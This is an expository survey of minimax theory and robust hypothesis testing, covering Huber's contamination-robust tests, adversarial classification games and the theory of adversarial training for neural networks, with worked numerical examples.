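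A rule is minimax if it is a best reply to some prior and its loss in every state is at most its expected loss under that prior, because the rule and the prior then form a saddle point. A best reply need not be minimax. In the coin example, every h is a best reply to the least favourable prior, including h = 0, which is always wrong about a two-headed coin. Only h = 2/3 also limits the error to 1/3 in both states.

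Wald's early theorems required the set of possible distributions to be compact and the loss to be continuous. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, pointed out that ordinary problems violate both conditions. The normal distributions with variance 1 do not form a compact set, because their means are unbounded. The 0-1 loss is discontinuous when the question is whether a mean is exactly zero. Wald proved that minimax rules exist under weak assumptions without the continuity condition and, for discrete data, without the compactness condition either. This is consistent with the integer game, because compactness on one side can be enough. A randomized test on discrete data assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible observation, and the set of all such tests is compact.

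### Huber's robust test

Suppose the observations all come from P₀ or all come from P₁, with densities p₀ and p₁. The usual test multiplies the ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) over all observations and decides for P₁ if the product exceeds a threshold. When P₀ and P₁ are exactly right, no other test has a lower weighted sum of the two error probabilities. Huber objected in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965) that a single bad observation can overturn the result. If P₀ and P₁ are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, the ratio is e^(x − 1/2), so one value misrecorded as 50 cancels the evidence from about 99 typical observations from P₀.

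Huber therefore assumed only that the true distribution lies near P₀ or near P₁. In one version, a fraction η of the data may come from any distribution H, so the possible distributions around P₀ are those of the form (1 − η)P₀ + ηH. In another, they are those within total variation distance η of P₀, meaning that the probability of any event differs from its probability under P₀ by at most η. In both cases, Huber proved that the minimax test raises any ratio below a number c′ to c′ and lowers any ratio above a number c″ to c″ before multiplying.

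The following example has three possible observations and η = 0.1. Q₀ and Q₁ are the least favourable distributions near P₀ and P₁.

| Observation | P₀ | P₁ | P₁/P₀ | Q₀ | Q₁ | Q₁/Q₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 2.37 |

An opponent who wants data from P₀ to pass for data from P₁ puts all the contamination on c, the strongest evidence for P₁. This raises the probability of c under P₀ from 0.1 to 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19. Similarly, the opponent puts all the contamination of P₁ on a, the strongest evidence for P₀. The likelihood ratio at c then falls from 5 to 2.37, which is the cap c″.

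Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, write out Huber's general formulas for the contamination model:

$$q_0=\begin{cases}(1-\eta)\,p_0 & \text{if } p_1/p_0<c''\\ (1-\eta)\,p_1/c'' & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad q_1=\begin{cases}(1-\eta)\,p_1 & \text{if } p_1/p_0>c'\\ (1-\eta)\,c'\,p_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The caps follow from requiring each density to have total probability 1. Dividing q₁ by q₀ gives the capped ratio, so Huber's robust test is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between Q₀ and Q₁. If η is too large, the two neighbourhoods overlap and no test can separate them. With total variation neighbourhoods, this happens once η reaches half the distance between P₀ and P₁.

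The guarantee depends on having the right η. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, constructed distributions for which underestimating η by even a tiny fraction of its value makes the test fail. As the number of observations grows, the test's two worst-case error probabilities add up to nearly 1, which is no better than flipping a coin.

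### Capacities and the Huber–Strassen theorem

Q₀ and Q₁ have to be the worst distributions for every threshold at once. With several observations, the likelihood ratio at which one observation tips the decision depends on the others, so a pair that was worst for only one threshold would be of little use. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor explain in *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) that if a pair is worst for every threshold with a single observation, independent draws from that pair are worst for any number of observations.

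To see why such a pair exists in the example, let v₀(A) be the highest probability that any contaminated version of P₀ gives to a set A. For any nonempty set, v₀(A) = 0.9 P₀(A) + 0.1. This is 0.19 for {c} and 0.55 for {b, c}, and Q₀ attains both values. Q₀ does not attain the maximum for every set, since it gives {b} a probability of 0.36 when 0.46 is possible. This does not matter, because no likelihood-ratio test decides for P₁ on b and for P₀ on c.

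Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, found the general property behind this. A capacity is a function v on sets that is 0 for the empty set and 1 for the whole space, never falls when a set grows, and behaves continuously along growing sequences of sets and shrinking sequences of closed sets. It is 2-alternating if, for all sets A and B,

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\ \le\ v(A)+v(B).$$

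An ordinary probability satisfies this with equality. In the contamination model, the inequality is strict when A and B are disjoint and nonempty, because the contamination term appears twice on the right side and once on the left.

A set of distributions can easily violate the 2-alternating condition. Suppose there are four outcomes and two distributions. The first puts probability 1/2 on each of outcomes 1 and 4, and the second puts 1/2 on each of 2 and 3. Let v be the larger of the two probabilities, and let A = {1, 2} and B = {1, 3}. Then v(A) and v(B) are both 1/2, but v(A ∪ B) is 1 and v(A ∩ B) is 1/2. The first distribution is worst for the intersection, and the second is worst for the union. The 2-alternating condition rules out this kind of conflict between nested sets.

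Bronevich (2011), in *The Description of Least Favorable Pairs in Huber-Strassen Theory, Finite Case*, gives a proof for finitely many outcomes that shows how the property works. Let A be the set of observations on which a test decides for P₁, and let Aᶜ be its complement. If errors under P₁ have weight t and errors under P₀ have weight 1 − t, the worst-case error of the test is

$$(1-t)\,v_0(A)+t\,v_1(A^c).$$

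Suppose A is optimal for the weight t and B is optimal for a larger weight s. Applying the 2-alternating inequality to v₀ and v₁ shows that replacing A by A ∩ B and B by A ∪ B cannot raise the sum of the two worst-case errors. That sum was already minimal, so A ∩ B is also optimal for t and A ∪ B for s. We can therefore choose nested optimal sets that grow with the weight on P₁.

The nested sets determine a likelihood ratio. An observation that enters the set at weight t gets the ratio (1 − t)/t, the value at which the evidence balances the weights. Bronevich then uses the 2-alternating property again to build one Q₀ and one Q₁ with these ratios that attain the highest possible error probabilities on all the nested sets. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test is optimal against this pair, and no other distributions in the two neighbourhoods cause it more error, so the test and the pair form a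 saddle point.

When the weights are fixed, the statistician does not need to randomize this test. The statistician in the coin example had to randomize because nature also chose how likely each hypothesis was. The classification game is closer to Huber's problem than to Wald's because the attacker cannot change the proportions of the classes.

The original theorem required a form of compactness that excluded contamination on the whole real line. Buja (1986), in *On the Huber-Strassen Theorem*, removed this restriction for contamination and total variation. Buja replaced the notion of closeness on the space of observations with one that makes the space compact but leaves the measurable sets unchanged. Since probabilities depend only on those sets, the testing problem stays the same.

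Huber and Strassen also showed that the 2-alternating condition is necessary in one sense. Augustin's survey *Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability by Globally Least Favorable Pairs* (1999) gives the finite version of this result, in which the condition must hold if a least favourable pair exists against every possible single alternative. Augustin argues that later researchers misread this as ruling out any generalization, and describes problems that have such a pair but don't satisfy the condition.

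Some natural neighbourhoods have no such pair. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) gives the example of neighbourhoods based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a single observation, a minimax rule still exists if the statistician may randomize, but multiplying ratios does not extend it to several observations. Pydi and Jog proved that neighbourhoods formed by moving inputs a limited distance do have the 2-alternating property in ordinary Euclidean space.

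### Spam filters and opponents who adapt

Huber imagined an opponent in order to obtain guarantees, but spammers really do rewrite messages to get past filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues studied a classifier facing an intruder who could change their behaviour to look innocent. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, call this work seminal but note that each player adapted only once. One round of adaptation need not end in an equilibrium, and even repeated rounds can fail to reach one. In matching pennies, players who keep choosing the best reply to each other's last pure choice repeat the same cycle of choices indefinitely.

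The interests of a spammer and a filter's owner are also not exactly opposed. If a filter blocks a legitimate message, the owner loses something and the spammer gains nothing. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer modelled such contests as prediction games that need not be zero-sum. Dritsoula and colleagues report that the three researchers restricted the filter to particular forms, such as logistic regression (which scores a message by a weighted sum of its features), and found conditions under which the game has a unique equilibrium in pure strategies.

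Uniqueness matters more here than in a zero-sum game, where any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. Without that property, two players aiming at different equilibria may both do badly. Convex loss functions do not guarantee uniqueness. If the defender picks w and the attacker picks z, both between 0 and 1, and each has a loss of (w − z)², every pair with w = z is an equilibrium. Adding a penalty of w² to the defender's loss changes the defender's best reply to z/2 and leaves w = z = 0 as the only equilibrium.

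The order of play also has a different effect. Suppose the defender loses 3 from spam under a lenient filter and 2 under a strict one, and the strict filter also blocks legitimate mail worth 2. The spammer gains 1 under the lenient filter and loses 1 under the strict one.

| Defender's cost, spammer's gain | Spammer sends | Spammer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient filter** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Strict filter** | 4, −1 | 2, 0 |

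If both choose at the same time, the lenient filter gives the defender a smaller loss whatever the spammer does, so the defender chooses it, the spammer sends, and the defender loses 3. If the defender publicly commits to the strict filter first, the spammer stays away and the defender loses only 2. Committing first can never help in a zero-sum game. Economists call the version with a public commitment a Stackelberg game, and many security models use it.

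### Randomizing between filters

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, considered an attacker who has to learn how a filter behaves by watching its decisions. They proved that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently from data, an attacker can efficiently learn to imitate it by using the classifier's outputs as training data. Randomizing between two classifiers makes the imitation imperfect. If the two disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs and the defender uses the first with probability p, the attacker's best imitation has an error rate of Δ times the smaller of p and 1 − p.

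Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of the classifiers without an attack, with e₂ no larger than e₁. The defender chooses p to maximize

$$\beta\,\Delta\min(p,1-p)-(1-\beta)\big(p\,e_1+(1-p)\,e_2\big),$$

where β is the importance of confusing the attacker relative to ordinary accuracy. From p = 0 to p = 1/2 this is a straight line, and beyond 1/2 it never rises. The best choice is therefore p = 1/2 if βΔ exceeds (1 − β)(e₁ − e₂), and the better classifier alone if it is smaller. Intermediate probabilities are optimal only in a tie. Suppose the classifiers disagree on 8% of inputs and have error rates of 6% and 3%. At β = 1/2 the defender should flip a fair coin, although one classifier makes twice as many errors. At β = 0.2 the defender should use only the better one.

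This objective rewards confusing the attacker but does not model the attack that follows. When Vorobeychik and Li added attacks, uniform randomization was still best against highly targeted ones, while the better classifier alone was usually best against indiscriminate ones. In their experiments on the Enron email collection, the two classifiers became more alike with more training data, and randomizing between them confused the attacker less. The definition of adversarial risk assumes an attacker who already knows both classifiers and their probabilities and so has nothing to work out. These results therefore do not settle whether randomizing helps against such an attacker.

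Dritsoula and colleagues solved for equilibria in a game that is not zero-sum. The defender faces an attacker with probability ρ, and otherwise a normal user whose behaviour x follows a fixed distribution. The attacker chooses x from a finite set and receives a payoff U(x, f), equal to a reward R(x), minus a penalty k if the filter f flags x. The defender receives −ρU(x, f) − F(f), where F(f) is the expected penalty for false alarms.

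False alarms do not depend on the attack, so replacing the attacker's payoff U(x, f) with ρU(x, f) + F(f) keeps the attacker's preferences among attacks the same against every filter. It also makes the two players' payoffs add up to zero. The new game has the same equilibria as the old one, and von Neumann's theorem applies to it. Dritsoula and colleagues used this equivalence to compute all the equilibria efficiently.

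They found that the defender must randomize, but only among filters that flag behaviour whose reward to the attacker exceeds some threshold. An attacker who mixes between two kinds of behaviour must expect the same payoff from both, so with rewards of 1 and 3 and a penalty of 4 for being detected, the defender must flag the more rewarding kind with a probability higher by (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2. The attacker mostly imitates normal users, but only within the most rewarding kinds of behaviour. Among these, an attack is equally likely whatever the defender observes, so the evidence is tied, much as it was after heads in the coin example.

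Dritsoula and colleagues criticize zero-sum models as too pessimistic, but their own game reduces to a zero-sum game because, apart from false alarms, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. The reduction would fail if stolen data were worth far more to their owner than to the thief, by a factor that differed for each kind of attack.

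## Why the conditions fail for neural network training, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 the classification game became a recipe for training neural networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed choosing a network's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

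This is the formula for adversarial risk with two changes. The defender picks parameters θ instead of a function, and L is a surrogate loss, a continuous stand-in for the 0-1 error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The 0-1 error is useless for training by small steps because a tiny change in θ usually leaves every predicted label the same.

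Mądry and colleagues call adversarial training a saddle point problem, but their formula defines only a min-max problem. That problem can have a solution even if the max-min value is lower and no saddle point exists.

### Training on the worst-case input

Training alternates between two steps. First, an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the ε-ball around each training input. It repeatedly changes every input value a little in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back onto the ball if it falls outside. The trainer then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked inputs.

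A network's accuracy under attack can depend heavily on the number of attack steps. Mądry and colleagues trained one network on single-step attacks, and it labelled 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under such an attack but none under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). A network of the same design trained on PGD attacks labelled 46% correctly under 20 steps.

The second step looks suspect, because the worst-case input depends on θ but the trainer treats it as fixed. Mądry and colleagues justify this with a theorem by John Danskin from 1967. For a single example (x, y), let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss and let M(θ) be the set of permitted inputs that attain it. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when θ moves in a direction h:

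$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{x'\in M(\theta)}\ h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x',y).$$

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. If there is only one worst-case input, φ has the same gradient as the loss at that input, so treating the input as fixed gives the correct gradient. The theorem requires a compact set of permitted inputs, a gradient that varies continuously with θ and x′, and an exact maximum. It does not require the loss to be convex or concave, or min-max to equal max-min. Training can therefore make sense as minimizing φ even if the game has no value.

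Neural networks only partly meet these requirements. Many use relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps at 0. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will never land exactly on such a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a version of the theorem that allows kinks, but this version also needs at least one exact worst-case input. An inexact one can give a zero gradient, which stops training.

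PGD guarantees at best a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the training step still makes progress against an attacker confined to that region.

Even an exact inner maximum does not guarantee a descent direction when several inputs tie for the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that a step against the gradient at any one worst-case input lowers the worst-case loss φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refutes this with a counterexample. Suppose a network has two parameters, and two inputs tie with gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1). A step in the direction (−2, −1), against the first gradient, lowers the loss on the first input at a rate of 5 but raises it on the second at a rate of 3, so the worst-case loss goes up.

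The average of the two gradients is (0, 1), and a step in the direction (0, −1) lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy based on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as a search for the best weighted combination of the gradients at several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robustness faster early in training. Ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine relu with batch normalization, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why.

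### Checking Sion's conditions

Danskin's theorem concerns only the min-max problem. Sion's theorem shows that min-max equals max-min if both strategy sets are convex, at least one is compact, and the payoff has the right kind of convexity and semicontinuity for each player.

On the attacker's side, the loss would have to be quasi-concave in the input, so it could not fall and then rise again along a line. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found many local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball. The loss dipped between these maxima, so it was not quasi-concave. However, the maxima had very similar losses, which may explain why PGD works well in practice. The experiment cannot rule out a rare input with a much higher loss.

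This failure does not affect the minimax equality. If the attacker chooses a perturbed distribution instead of a single input, the expected loss is linear in that distribution, and any mixture of two perturbed distributions is also a perturbed distribution. In ordinary Euclidean space, the set of perturbed distributions is also compact because no mass can move further than ε. The irregular shape of the loss still makes a worst-case input hard to compute.

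The defender's parameters are unbounded, so their set is not compact. Suppose the positive inputs are at 2, the negative ones are at −2, and the budget is 1. A classifier with score wx gives the positive label the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The attacker moves the inputs to 1 and −1, where the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−w)). This is 0.31 at w = 1 and 0.007 at w = 5, and it approaches 0 as w grows, so the infimum is 0 but no classifier attains it. If the weights were capped, some classifier would attain the infimum. Minimax equality does not need the cap, since compactness on the attacker's side is enough.

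Quasi-convexity in the parameters is the condition that cannot be rescued so easily. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x)+a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2x).$$

With (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) = (1, 1, −1, −1), the network a₁relu(w₁x) + a₂relu(w₂x) computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. Swapping the two units changes the parameters to (−1, −1, 1, 1) but leaves the function the same. The average of the two parameter vectors is (0, 0, 0, 0), which gives the zero function.

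Every point on the segment between the two vectors has the form s · (1, 1, −1, −1), with s running from 1 to −1, and the network's output there is s²x. The table shows the squared loss when the input and the correct output are both 1, and the worst-case loss when an attacker may move the input by up to 0.1.

| s | Output at x = 1 | Squared loss | Worst-case squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
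| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1/2 | 1/4 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The loss rises above both of its end values, so it is not quasi-convex, with or without the attack.

Larger networks have the same problem. Averaging a network's weights over all orderings of the units in one hidden layer gives every unit in that layer the same weights, so the layer can do no more than a single unit could. Under quasi-convexity, the averaged network's loss would be no higher than the original's. Quasi-convexity therefore fails whenever the network needs more than one unit in that layer to reach its loss.

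Sion's theorem requires the loss to be lower semicontinuous in θ and upper semicontinuous in the attack, for both classes. The 0-1 loss can fail this requirement because, unlike a continuous surrogate loss, it jumps at the decision boundary. Suppose a network labels an input positive when its score is at least 0. When the score reaches 0, the loss on a positive point drops to 0, so it is lower semicontinuous, while the loss on a negative point jumps to 1, so it is upper semicontinuous. If we count a score of 0 as an error for both classes, the attacker has a worst-case input but the defender may have no best θ.

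Sion's theorem does not guarantee that the game has a value when the defender must choose one parameter vector. A particular network may still have no duality gap, because Sion's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The example of the defender limited to f₁ and f₂ shows that a gap is possible.

### What gradient methods can find

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that deciding whether an exact or approximate saddle point exists is NP-hard for smooth payoffs, so no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. The paper therefore studies a local version of a saddle point, in which neither player can improve by more than α by moving a distance of at most δ.

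How demanding this condition is depends on δ. If δ is small enough compared with α, every pair of choices qualifies, because the payoff cannot change by α over such a short distance. If δ is about as large as the whole strategy set, a solution may not exist. For an intermediate range of δ, a solution always exists, but not every pair qualifies. Daskalakis and colleagues define this range by δ < √(2α/S), where S limits how fast the gradient can change. They prove existence using Brouwer's theorem, by which any continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. Their map sends each pair of choices to the pair one gradient step later, with the minimizer stepping downhill and the maximizer uphill.

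A fixed point of this map can be a poor solution. In the earlier game with payoff (x − y)², the pair x = y = 1/2 is a fixed point because both slopes are zero there. The payoff at that point is 0, the worst possible value for the maximizer. Moving to 0 or 1 would raise the payoff to 1/4, but a short move of length δ raises it by only δ². In adversarial training, an attack at such a point may be weak.

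Finding even these weak solutions is hard in the worst case. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. The standard example is to find another endpoint in a huge network of one-way paths, given the start of one path. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game that need not be zero-sum is also PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

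They also proved, without relying on an unproved assumption, that an algorithm that learns about the payoff only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points may need exponentially many queries as the number of variables grows. For minimization, a number of queries proportional to S/α is enough, because every sufficiently short downhill step lowers the loss and these reductions accumulate. In a game, one player's progress undoes the other's. With the payoff xy, each simultaneous step of length η multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point at (0, 0) by 1 + η², so the players spiral away from it. Better gradient methods solve this game because it is convex for one player and concave for the other.

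The 2020 hardness proof did not directly apply to adversarial classification because its constraints tied the players' choices together, whereas the perturbation budget in classification does not depend on the network's weights. Hardness proofs for equilibria often make one player imitate the other. In a zero-sum game, the imitated player then has an incentive to move away from the imitator, and the 2020 proof used the joint constraints to prevent that.

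*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that min-max optimization is PPAD-hard even when neither player's choice restricts the other's options. The proof builds a payoff from two hard problems. The players' choices solve the first problem if they stay apart where they should, and the second if they come together.

Three further results followed within the year:

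- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, extended the exponential query bound to players with separate constraints.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic payoffs in which each variable appears in at most three terms.
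- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, gave each player a single number to choose. Any deterministic algorithm then needs a number of queries that grows at least like 1/√α, so making α a hundred times smaller can cost ten times as many queries.

All these bounds concern worst-case payoffs. They rule out a general proof that gradient methods will find a local solution quickly, so any such guarantee must use more specific properties of the problem. They do not show that ordinary networks and photographs produce worst-case payoffs, so they are compatible with the success of PGD training.

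One option is to assume a weaker attacker. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (Fiez, Jin and colleagues, 2021) restricts the attacker to running a fixed set of algorithms, such as a given number of gradient steps, and keeping the best result. If each algorithm's output changes smoothly with θ, the defender can differentiate through the attack. The method finds an approximately stationary point with a number of gradient computations proportional to 1/α⁴, and it cannot cycle. It protects only against those algorithms, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

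The method in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) needs only about 1/α² steps, but its analysis assumes that the maximizer's gradient changes at a minimum rate near approximate stationary points. If the maximizer is unconstrained, it is enough for the payoff to curve in every direction near those points. A relu network with ten classes does not meet this condition on CIFAR-10. Its scores are linear in the input away from the kinks, so cross-entropy curves in at most nine of the 3,072 input dimensions. The paper gives separate conditions for constrained problems.

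### Convexity in functions

In the swapped-units example, both parameter vectors represent the function x, so averaging the two functions gives x again. The loss is convex in the network's output but not in its parameters. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) used this distinction to prove a minimax theorem in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*.

Gidel and colleagues assume that the payoff is convex in the minimizer's model and concave in the maximizer's, where a model is the function or probability distribution that a network represents. The functions that networks of a fixed size can represent still do not form a convex set, because the average of two of them may need a larger network. Gidel and colleagues therefore first allow all averages and mixtures of models. If the original sets of models are compact, the enlarged game has a value by Sion's theorem.

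They then show that an average of finitely many models can come close to the value. The number of models needed grows roughly in proportion to q/α², where q is the number of parameters in each model and α is the permitted error. Finally, they replace the average with a single network. If the models compute functions, this network can simply contain them side by side and average their outputs. The construction is harder for models that generate distributions. A network that turns a random number between 0 and 1 into a data point can imitate a mixture by using a different part of the interval for each member, with small errors where the parts meet.

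The final theorem requires more than convexity:

- the payoff is linear in each player's model;
- small changes in the parameters or in the models cause only proportionally small changes in the payoff;
- every parameter lies between −R and R;
- networks that represent distributions use relu, take a single random number as input and produce outputs between 0 and 1.

Let w* be the maximizer's network and θ* the minimizer's, each with p parameters. The theorem states that some such pair satisfies

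$$\max_{w}\ \Phi(w,\theta^*)\ \le\ \min_{\theta}\ \Phi(w^*,\theta)+\alpha+\frac{2\tilde L}{R},$$

where Φ is the payoff and L̃ limits how fast it changes with the models. The maximum and minimum range only over smaller networks with q parameters. In other words, the most that a small maximizer can get from θ* is at most α + 2L̃/R more than what w* secures against every small minimizer. The term 2L̃/R comes from the imperfect imitation of mixtures and shrinks as the weights are allowed to grow.

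Each small network can have at most about α√p parameters, because averaging about q/α² networks with q parameters each takes q²/α² parameters in total, which must fit within p. With p = 100 million and α = 0.01, the limit is about 100 parameters per network, before constants and a logarithmic factor. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable pair exists, and training may not find it.

The theorem only partly fits classification. The 0-1 error of a randomized classifier is linear in its label probabilities and in the perturbed distribution, as the theorem requires. Cross-entropy is convex but not linear in the probabilities, so only the first step of the argument applies to it. PGD also attacks each input separately instead of using a network to generate the attacks. The paper's main applications are image generation, StarCraft II and the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders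 divide troops among battlefields. Stronger minimax theorems for surrogate losses assume that the defender can use any function, so they do not cover a network of fixed size.

### Alternating best replies

A game can have a good equilibrium that a natural training procedure never reaches. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a linear classifier with weights w and labels y of +1 or −1. The loss on an example is max(0, 1 − y w·x), plus a penalty on large weights. Given the label, the features are independent and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The attacker may change each feature by at most ε. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

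Suppose a feature has mean 0.3y, the attacker's budget is 0.5, and the classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The worst attack subtracts 0.5y, which changes the mean to −0.2y. A classifier trained to completion on the attacked data then gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker responds by adding 0.5y to the original feature, which changes the mean to 0.8y, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

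Balcan and colleagues showed that the weights on weak features can never converge to a nonzero value. Training as a whole fails to converge when there are enough weak features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough. They assume that each weak feature's mean is less than half of the adversary's budget, and that one robust feature equals the correct label with limited probability. Many weak features together can predict the label well, so training keeps putting weight back on them.

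The game nevertheless has an equilibrium in pure strategies, and every equilibrium has the same classifier. The attacker shifts the robust features by the full budget towards the wrong class, and shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its mean zero. In the numerical example, the attacker subtracts 0.3y from each non-robust feature, although the budget allows 0.5y. The classifier's best reply ignores the non-robust features, so the attacker has no reason to change the attack on them.

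Alternating best replies miss this solution because a full-strength attack overshoots it. The worst attack on a linear classifier has a formula, and Balcan and colleagues also considered substituting it into the loss and minimizing the result directly, which gives a robust classifier. The worst-case loss is convex in w, so gradient descent also approaches the minimum if the steps shrink suitably and the attack is recomputed before each one. The non-convergence proof applies to a defender who trains to completion between attacks. Practical training lies somewhere between that procedure and recomputing the attack before every step.

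### When the players need different losses

A surrogate loss makes training possible, but it can give the attacker the wrong goal. Cross-entropy is useful in ordinary training because it is an upper bound on the 0-1 error, up to a constant factor, so lowering it far enough must lower the error. The attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the error. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) criticize the usual objective for this reason in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*.

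In a numerical version of their example, there are ten classes, the first is correct, and the attacker can reach two inputs. At input A the network gives probability 0.11 to the correct class, 0.09 to the second class and 0.10 to each of the others. At input B it gives 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to the second.

| | Label the network outputs | Cross-entropy | Best wrong probability minus correct one |
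|---|---|---|---|
| **Input A** | correct | 2.21 | −0.01 |
| **Input B** | wrong | 0.71 | +0.02 |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks A and fails, although B would succeed. Maximizing the last column instead avoids this mistake. Robey and colleagues prove that if the attacker maximizes the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one, the result is an adversarial example whenever the maximum is positive, and no adversarial example exists if it is negative. The margin is continuous, so the attacker can look for the maximum with gradient methods, running one search per wrong class. As with PGD, the guarantee holds only if the attacker finds the exact maximum.

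The defender should still minimize cross-entropy, but at the input the attacker chooses to maximize the margin. The two players then have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum and von Neumann's and Sion's theorems do not apply. The order of play is also fixed, because the attacker always moves second, in response to the network.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the margin attack matched AutoAttack, a strong but more complicated collection of attacks. Training with the margin attack gave about the same robustness as standard methods and avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data declines as training continues.

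The usual surrogate, cross-entropy, can still give a guarantee about robustness, so Robey and colleagues' conclusion that it voids all such guarantees is too strong. If the network mislabels an input, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The adversarial risk is therefore at most the average worst-case cross-entropy divided by log 2. A defender who could compute the true worst case and make it small would have a valid guarantee. In the example, however, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

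### Replacing the inner maximum with a convex condition

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) avoids the search for a worst-case input. It considers two classes and inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. It limits the classifier's boundary volume, which is the probability that an input lies within ε of a point that the classifier labels differently. The benchmark is the lowest ordinary error of any classifier whose boundary volume is at most Kε for every budget ε.

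Their algorithm finds a classifier whose error is within α of this benchmark and whose boundary volume is at most a constant multiple of Kε. It is agnostic, so it works even if no classifier in the benchmark class fits the labels well. An attack can succeed only if the classifier is already wrong or the input is close to the boundary, so the adversarial risk is at most the sum of the ordinary error and the boundary volume.

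Earlier algorithms fitted a polynomial to the labels and classified inputs by its sign. The resulting classifier could be as accurate as the best robust classifier without being robust, because a polynomial's boundary can wind back and forth through the data. Requiring the polynomial to vary little over each ε-ball would address this, but computing its maximum and minimum over a ball is NP-hard.

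Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with an extra coordinate a and require

$$\|\nabla_xQ(x,a)\|\ \le\ \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

The condition means that Q rises at least as fast with a as it can fall in any direction of x. If x′ is within ε of x, then along the straight line from (x′, 0) to (x, ε), the increase from a outweighs any loss from the change in x. Q(x′, 0) is therefore at most Q(x, ε) and, by the same argument, at least Q(x, −ε). These two numbers bound the polynomial's values on the ball without any search. The condition is convex in the coefficients of Q, whereas a network's loss is not convex in its weights. The algorithm enforces the condition only on average, then smooths Q so that the bounds still hold well enough.

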